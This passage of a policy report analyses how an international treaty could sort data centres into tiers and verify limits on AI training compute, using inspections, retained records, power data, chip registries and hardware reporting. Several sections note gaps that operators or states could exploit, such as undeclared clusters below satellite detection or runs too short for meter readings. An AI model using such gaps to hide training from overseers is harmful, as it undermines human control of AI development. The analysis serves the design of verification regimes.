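The point about witnesses is somewhat persuasive for the inference site, where a large training run would be unusual. Training is routine at the campus, so an engineer there might not know that one run had passed a limit. Negotiators could improve the rule by letting commercial use lower a site by at most one tier. The campus and the inference site would then join the state cluster in Tier 2. But the rule would still treat a building that could repeat Grok 4's run in seven weeks the same as one that needed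 eight years.

### Danger alone

The danger-only rule puts the campus where most people would expect it. Its oddest result is that the inference site, which handles private messages from perhaps millions of people, would face the strictest inspections, while the state cluster, where no outsider sees anything, would face lighter ones.

MIRI would probably answer that inference chips can switch to training at any time, and that operators can't get around a rule by finding customers if the rule doesn't consider them. Both points are correct, but the first depends on how the site is wired. With current methods, chips must exchange far more data for training than for inference, so the MIRI draft would let officials limit the speed of a site's connections to keep it from training. An inference site that accepted slow links would be less dangerous and could move to a lower tier for that reason,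 without a trade test. This solution may not last, because developers are learning to train over slower links, as DeepSeek did with its H800s.

The results also depend heavily on which limit the treaty uses. If it banned runs above 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, the campus would need about three months to break the ban, the inference site 19 months and the state cluster 16 years. With the same one-day and one-month cut-offs, all five sites would be in Tier 3. By contrast, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would put all five under monitoring, including the shop if its cards counted as AI chips. The "danger alone" test is less objective than it sounds, because somebody first has to decide which training run is dangerous, and the published proposals disagree by a factor of 1,000.

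### Frequent visits with narrow access

The MIRI draft contains a rule close to the split rule in this example, but it protects military secrets rather than commercial ones. Its technical body would vary the checks according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and open fewer areas to foreign inspectors. MIRI concedes that unequal treatment might make the agreement look unfair.

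In the example, the rule requires monthly inspections of the campus but limits what inspectors may see. Such narrow access suits a high limit on run size much better than a low one. Suppose inspectors may count the chips and read the electricity meter but not see the job records. The campus can do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a tenth of a day, and no meter reading would reveal it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need all the chips for 96 days. Inspectors could calculate whether the site had used enough power for such a run, though not whether the power had gone to one job or to thousands.

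The state cluster gets fewer visits, but inspectors have full access because it has no customers whose secrets need protection. Its owner would object strongly. If the treaty also exempted military secrets, as MIRI's version partly does, inspectors would come once a year and see little.

A state could keep a cluster of 5,000 H100s out of every tier by not declaring it. The cluster would draw about 7 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. In a test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

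The split rule's failures are arguably easier to repair. Commercial customers can narrow the scope of a site's inspections but not reduce their number, so a treaty could set a minimum scope that every high-danger site must accept. For the campus, that minimum would have to include some record of how it divided its chips among jobs. The trade discount can't be repaired this way, because its protection of industry takes effect before any inspection begins. Of the three rules, the split rule seems the best basis for a treaty, but only if the minimum is high enough to show whether someone has broken the limit.

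### Is there an AI Schedule 1?

No accelerator meets Schedule 1's criterion of "little or no use" for permitted purposes. The chips in the state cluster may be used only for secret work, but companies elsewhere use identical chips to answer customers' questions.

Very large training runs don't fit either. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many people use them. MIRI's ban applies something like Schedule 1 control to an activity with a large market. The chemical guidelines might allow this, since they only require members to consider the trade criterion. But AI companies would be giving up their main product, whereas the chemical industry could accept a ban on sarin because it didn't sell it.

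Software offers better candidates. A model trained only to break into power grids would be fairly close to sarin, with great potential for harm and almost no legitimate buyers. Governments might keep a few such models for testing defences, as the CWC lets each member hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as protection. But a model can be copied in minutes, so a limit on quantity would not work.

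Another candidate is research on evading the treaty. The MIRI draft would restrict training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its computing thresholds, and few people would have an innocent reason to develop one. But related work has plenty of commercial value. A company may learn to train one model across five data centres only to use the electricity available at each.

For hardware, then, an AI Schedule 1 would be empty today. A treaty could still have a strictest tier, but it would have to choose sites for that tier by how dangerous they are and accept that nearly all of them are commercial.

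### How the chemical lists changed

A tier table also needs a procedure for changing it. CWC members can change the Schedules through the procedure for technical changes to the treaty's annexes, which is quicker than amending the treaty itself. Under Article XV, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change, members have another 90 days to object. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified. Even without opposition, the process can last about 14 months.

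A single objection sends the proposal to the yearly conference of all members. This happened with the first changes ever made to the Schedules. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a Soviet-developed type of nerve agent that the Schedules did not include. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals on 16 October 2018, and that the Council recommended the proposal the following January.

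Russia objected to that proposal in April 2019, and Burundi objected to a separate Russian one, according to CBW Events (2019). Russia changed its position after other members accepted the additions it had proposed, Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference adopted both sets of changes in November. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date they took effect, 600 days after the first proposal.

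This case was commercially easy because no industry sells Novichok. The delay was tolerable because the general purpose criterion had made the weapon illegal all along. But if the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would rise about 4.5-fold while members waited 600 days for one change to take effect.

### Fixed, indexed or expert-revised?

As chips become more common, a cluster of any given size makes up a smaller share of the world's AI compute. A cluster of 10,000 H100s was about 1/2,000 of the total at the end of 2025. If the world's stock tripled every year, it would be about 1/54,000 three years later. That is a reason to raise the compute threshold so that it no longer covers the cluster's owner. Meanwhile, better algorithms let the same cluster produce a more capable model, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

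A treaty could index its threshold to either trend. Pistillo and colleagues report that the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Here is what would happen to MIRI's ban if it followed the lower of those rates, or the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms:

| Threshold | At the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
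| Lowered threefold a year to match better algorithms | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Raised fourfold a year to match the largest runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

After four years, the two indexed thresholds differ by a factor of about 20,000. The choice between them depends on the treaty's purpose. A government that fears falling behind a rival would let the threshold rise because it wants to watch the largest runs, while one that fears a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, would have to let it fall.

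A threshold that falls every year soon becomes unworkable. If MIRI's limit of 16 H100s were cut to a third each year, it would reach the power of a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, in about three and a half years. Partly to avoid this, MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms. If those restrictions worked, the threshold could stay where it was, but restricting research is far more intrusive than any tier table.

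A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan around, but it goes out of date the fastest. Expert revision could respond to events that no index predicts, such as a sudden improvement in algorithms. California chose a weak form of expert revision. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

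The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These would be good criteria for a treaty too. They count against changing the limits often, because a developer planning a six-month run needs to know which limit will apply when it ends.

MIRI would give its experts more power. The Director-General could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the technical body would test models trained under supervision to see whether the limits were still safe. But an emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the Council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The earlier version of the draft, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 that could approve changes by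 majority vote. The newer arrangement reflects power more realistically and makes the limits hard to loosen under commercial pressure, but it also lets either country cancel an emergency tightening by withholding approval for 30 days.

Reversing that default would help. Experts could move a threshold by up to, say, a factor of three in a year, and the change would stand unless a majority of members rejected it. Larger changes would need a vote. Governments might refuse, because this would give officials some control over an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The alternative is to negotiate every revision as members did in 2019, when it took a nerve agent attack to start the process and a bargain with Russia to finish it.

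## Can a light-touch tier reveal anything without burdening ordinary computing?

Whichever rule a treaty uses to sort data centres, most will probably end up in a tier that inspectors rarely visit. In the two lightest classes of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site has about a 3 per cent chance of inspection in any year. At that rate, visits alone would reveal almost nothing about AI training. A chemical reactor may hold traces of what it produced last month, but a chip looks the same whether or not it has been used in a training run.

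### Visits and short training runs

Suppose a company spends three months training a forbidden model at a site with a 3 per cent yearly chance of inspection. The chance that inspectors arrive during the run is a quarter of that, or 0.75 per cent. For a ten-day run, which is how long Colossus 2 would need to repeat Grok 4's training, the chance is less than 0.1 per cent.

More visits would help only if there were a great many of them. If a treaty covered 1,000 data centres, inspectors would have to visit 500 different sites every quarter, or make 2,000 visits a year, to have an even chance of being at the right site during a three-month run. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. The figure of 1,000 falls within a 2023 estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, which its authors thought was probably too low.

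An inspectorate of that size is conceivable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If each data-centre visit took 8.3 inspector-days, the average for an ordinary chemical plant, 2,000 visits would require 166 inspectors, each on site for 100 days a year. Paying them $500,000 each, the bottom of the range for senior engineers at leading AI developers, would cost $83 million a year. That is roughly the OPCW's budget, but less than a ten-thousandth of annual world spending on AI chips and data centres.

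The bigger problem is that inspectors who arrived during a forbidden run might not notice it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about what it is running without special tools.

Permanent inspectors wouldn't solve this either. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty Americans at a time lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Thirty inspectors at each of 1,000 data centres would be 30,000 people, about 300 times as many as the OPCW has, and they would have nothing comparable to a missile to look for.

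### Records that outlast the run

The odds improve if operators have to keep records of what their chips did, because a visit can then uncover a run that ended years earlier. The table assumes that inspectors choose sites at random each year, that the records are accurate, and that inspectors always recognise a forbidden run in them.

| How long operators keep records | Chance of uncovering a three-month run at 3% a year | Yearly visits to 1,000 sites for an even chance |
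|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.75% | 2,000 |
| 1 year | 3% | 500 |
| 3 years | 9% | 206 |
| 5 years | 14% | 129 |
| 10 years | 26% | 67 |

With five years of records, inspectors would need about 130 visits a year for an even chance of detecting a violation, fewer than the OPCW already makes. A company that broke the rules would also risk being caught through those records for five years instead of three months.

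The drawback is that inspectors might not find the evidence until four years after the run, long after the developer has put the model to use. Retained records are therefore better for deterring violations than for giving the early warning that Daley hopes to get from compute. Operators could shorten the delay by sending the inspectorate a short monthly summary, which inspectors could check against the full records during their visits.

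Inspectors could check a random sample of the records instead of reading them all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, inspectors making 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

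A training run the size of Grok 4's would take up about 2 per cent of the yearly capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If 2 per cent of a company's job records were false, 150 random checks would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, so a data centre with ten times as many records needs no more checks. But each check must be able to tell a false record from a true one, which is much harder than choosing which records to check.

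Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would stop an operator from rewriting its records. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes at all. The operator stores the data, and the inspectorate receives only the hashes. Later the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

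Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, with comparatively cheap parts. They estimate that storing the data would cost a negligible fraction of the price of a modern data centre. They have not yet tested the complete device, and it works only if inspectors can confirm that every connection passes through it. That requires close physical monitoring of the building, so the device suits a few very large sites better than a light-touch tier.

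### What could replace most visits?

A light tier could collect four kinds of information without site visits. The table compares them, using the readiness ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. "Usable now" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near term" means that engineering work remains but doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

| Information | What it shows | Who bears most of the cost | Readiness |
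|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale and transfer records | Who owns how many chips | Chip makers and sellers | Trade data usable now; chip registry in the near term |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents how much compute | Cloud companies | Billing records usable now; identity checks in the near term |
| Power data | Roughly how large and how busy a site is | Electricity suppliers and site operators | Usable now for totals; near term for recognising AI work |
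| Automated reports from hardware | How much computation the chips did, and perhaps what kind | Chip makers at first, then operators | Needs research and development |

Sale records place almost no burden on the companies that use AI chips. They are practical because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need, and only three firms make their high-speed memory. Even without a registry, Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, counted as H100-equivalents. A treaty could require sellers to report the rest. But sale records don't show what owners do with the chips.

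Location checks would help keep the registry accurate after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system for checking location by timing signals from chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It would need only a few dozen trusted servers. Chip owners would have little to do beyond keeping the software up to date.

Cloud companies already know much of what an inspectorate would ask them, because they record which chips each customer used and for how long in order to bill them. Under one proposal, the companies would total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a treaty's limit. They wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code.

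The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 briefing *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar system. Developers would tell their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would confirm they had done so before supplying the chips. The board compares this to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking identities.

Cloud checks work best when the company renting out the chips is independent of the one using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, but Google and Meta own their main clusters, so those two would have no outside provider to check them.

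Power data covers both owners and renters, and electricity suppliers already collect it for billing. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, whereas demand from an office building falls in the evening. But other businesses also use power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills and 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A treaty would therefore need to combine meter readings with a list of who owns AI chips.

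Power data becomes less useful as sites get smaller. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Millions of mid-size commercial customers use around that much.

Software can sometimes recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and processor activity. In tests on an MIT dataset, such programs identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if few jobs are training runs. Suppose a program is wrong about 5 per cent of jobs of every kind, and 100 of the 10,000 jobs it examines are training runs. It would find 95 of them and raise 495 false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no published study has measured how often programs using power data alone raise false alarms.

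### Reports from the hardware itself

Automated hardware reports could reveal the most, but they are the least ready. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, not to provide evidence that foreign inspectors would trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. The total would be 5.5 to 8 years.

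In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would be left alone.

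The technological layers still have unsolved security problems, but states could start using the people-based ones with little preparation. Whistleblower programmes also place almost no burden on ordinary companies. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter calling for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Signing a letter is much easier than reporting an employer, but the number of signatories suggests that some employees would use a reporting channel.

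Estimates of how soon the technology could be ready vary widely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could do so after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts expected hardware useful between rival states to be in production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought such hardware was impossible.

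More recent work is encouraging but hasn't settled the disagreement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, likewise says many methods are not ready for use at scale.

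One of those methods is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation took place as claimed without revealing the data behind it. Producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. Researchers have narrowed that gap in the last two years, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of the computing these proofs require, still lists seven problems to solve before the proofs are practical. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on sale records, customer records and electricity meters.

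### Would coarse information be enough?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose remote monitoring first and site visits second. They would add voluntary company reports and limit routine visits to facilities in the top tier. In the arms control treaties they studied, institutions with their own inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, also supports this division. It scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively members verified compliance. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. The low-risk agreements relied mostly on monitoring requirements and agreed triggers for inspection. The paper suggests similar reporting and triggers for advanced AI models, since deep access would be harder to carry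 out and to justify.

Their results also show how much depends on politics. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between two equally matched rivals, scored 59. The researchers chose the scoring weights themselves, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

Suppose a light tier's sale records show that a site has 10,000 H100s, and its electricity use suggests that all of them are busy. The operator's customer records account for only 9,500. The other 500 would need 58 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 79 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. If the treaty is meant to catch runs as large as Grok 4's, the inspectorate can ignore the gap or send a letter.

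The same 5 per cent error at Colossus 2 would leave about 74,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough to repeat Grok 4's run in about six and a half months. Coarse data can therefore be adequate at small sites but useless at large ones. That suits a tiered treaty, provided that sites are assigned to the light tier based on how dangerous they are. If a large commercial market were enough to qualify Colossus 2 for that tier, the inspectorate's data would be too coarse to detect a violation there.

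Whether a light tier can reveal a banned run depends as much on the treaty's compute limit as on the size of the site. A 10,000-chip site can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and monthly totals wouldn't distinguish such a run from other work. A light tier could therefore support a ban on runs above 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but not the lower limit in the MIRI draft.

False alarms would take up some of the time saved by making fewer visits. If 1,000 sites reported monthly and 2 per cent of reports contained an innocent mismatch, the inspectorate would have 240 queries a year, most of which it could settle by email. But exporters' and importers' figures disagreed for 70 per cent of the larger chemical transfers in 2023, and at that rate it would have 8,400 a year. To avoid this, members would have to agree from the start on how to count chips, when a sale takes place and how large a mismatch to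 tolerate.

### How much paperwork?

The best official estimate of the burden comes from a draft rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule, which never took effect, would have required reports on large training runs and clusters. It was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not finalised.

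The rule covered any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, about that of 100,000 H100s. The executive order had set the link threshold at 100 gigabits a second.

Every quarter, companies would have emailed the bureau about any such run or cluster planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about their training plans, their protection against theft, who owned the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped this work would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

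The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. It thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time. At $200 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $1 million a year, compared with about $47 billion for the Colossus 2 data centre alone.

These forecasts come from the agency that wanted the rule, and nobody can check them because companies never reported under it. The number of companies covered would probably also have grown. Each of the five largest sites now has more than seven times the computing power that would have triggered the rule, although the bureau planned to update its thresholds.

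Still, 333 hours is far more than a light tier should require. A Schedule 3 declaration takes a chemical company only 2.5 hours, by the bureau's estimate. If 1,000 data centres each spent 333 hours a year on reports, the total would be 333,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 170 people. If they each filed a 2.5-hour form every quarter instead, the total would be 10,000 hours a year, twice the American estimate for at most 15 companies.

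A short form could have questions on the number of chips, the electricity used, the largest customers and the largest single computing job. It would have no room for any on safety tests or cybersecurity, so it would show whether a site might have broken a limit on computation but not whether its models were dangerous.

Short reports also depend on the honesty of the people filing them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them. A treaty could have each report compared with records from the seller and the electricity supplier, which would take the site's staff almost no time.

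### Trade secrets

AI companies could reasonably object that even a short form contains valuable information. The number of chips a company has ordered can help a rival predict the size of its next model, and a training plan can reveal when the model will be ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could give away other strategic information.

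The American proposal would have protected companies by having the bureau treat every answer as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish such information unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A company might accept that promise from its own government but would have less reason to trust an international body whose staff came from rival countries, even if they signed secrecy agreements as OPCW staff do.

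Collecting less detail better protects companies' commercial information. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that power sensors give only a rough picture of a data centre, which can be an advantage when companies fear commercial leaks. The chemical treaty's output bands protect companies in the same way. A band is acceptable if even the largest site in it could not come close to breaking the treaty's limit unnoticed.

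Another reply is that technical methods, described in Lawfare, let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. For a compute limit, the program could add up the operations in each job and report only whether any job exceeded the limit. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by Dong published by Tsinghua University, makes a similar case to Chinese readers, so the idea has support in both countries.

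Recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a program runs and lets an outsider confirm which program ran. It is not yet practical for training or running the largest models, and it offers limited protection against someone who can tamper with the chip. It could make a light tier more private within a few years, but today a company would mostly have to rely on legal promises and a short reporting form for privacy.

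### Spying through inspection

Governments also worry, as Vaynman and Volpe describe, that a rival's inspectors will learn things unrelated to the treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and treats it as the main political obstacle to some agreements.

One argument for a light tier is that fewer visits would mean fewer opportunities to spy. Remote instruments raise the same suspicion, though, since a foreign-made meter could send back more than it should. Cankaya and colleagues address this without requiring either side to trust a processor the other built. They split the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes to the inspectorate, so the operator receives a copy of everything sent and can confirm that nothing but the hashes is leaving the building.

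Baker and co-authors are more cautious about equipment that can enforce rules as well as check them. Letting a foreign authority switch off chips threatens a country's hospitals and banks, which is more serious than the privacy concern raised by chips that report their location. A light tier doesn't need that power, and a treaty could limit the tier's instruments to reporting.

Negotiators can also leave out whatever they can't check without intrusive inspection. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because, according to War on the Rocks, verifying an underground ban would have required such inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. An AI treaty that restricted only very large training runs would be easier to accept for the same reason, and would leave governments free to do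 everything below the limit.

### Small firms and open-source projects

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the American proposal on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Omaar argued that computing thresholds might miss highly capable models yet burden open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use.

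The complaint about burden is weak at the bureau's thresholds. A project with 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The bureau described every company it expected to cover as a "well-resourced" technology company and found no significant effect on small businesses. Some of the largest open-source models might qualify, but their developers are not small.

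Omaar's other complaint is harder to answer, because better training methods let developers build capable models with less computation. Lowering the threshold to catch those models would bring small organisations under the treaty. A report that takes 333 hours is trivial for Google, but it would take a company with ten employees nearly 2 per cent of its staff's working time.

The number of sites would grow quickly as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Many have no AI chips, but somebody would have to find out which do. If all of them filled in the 2.5-hour form every quarter, it would take 100,000 to 300,000 hours a year, 20 to 60 times the American estimate.
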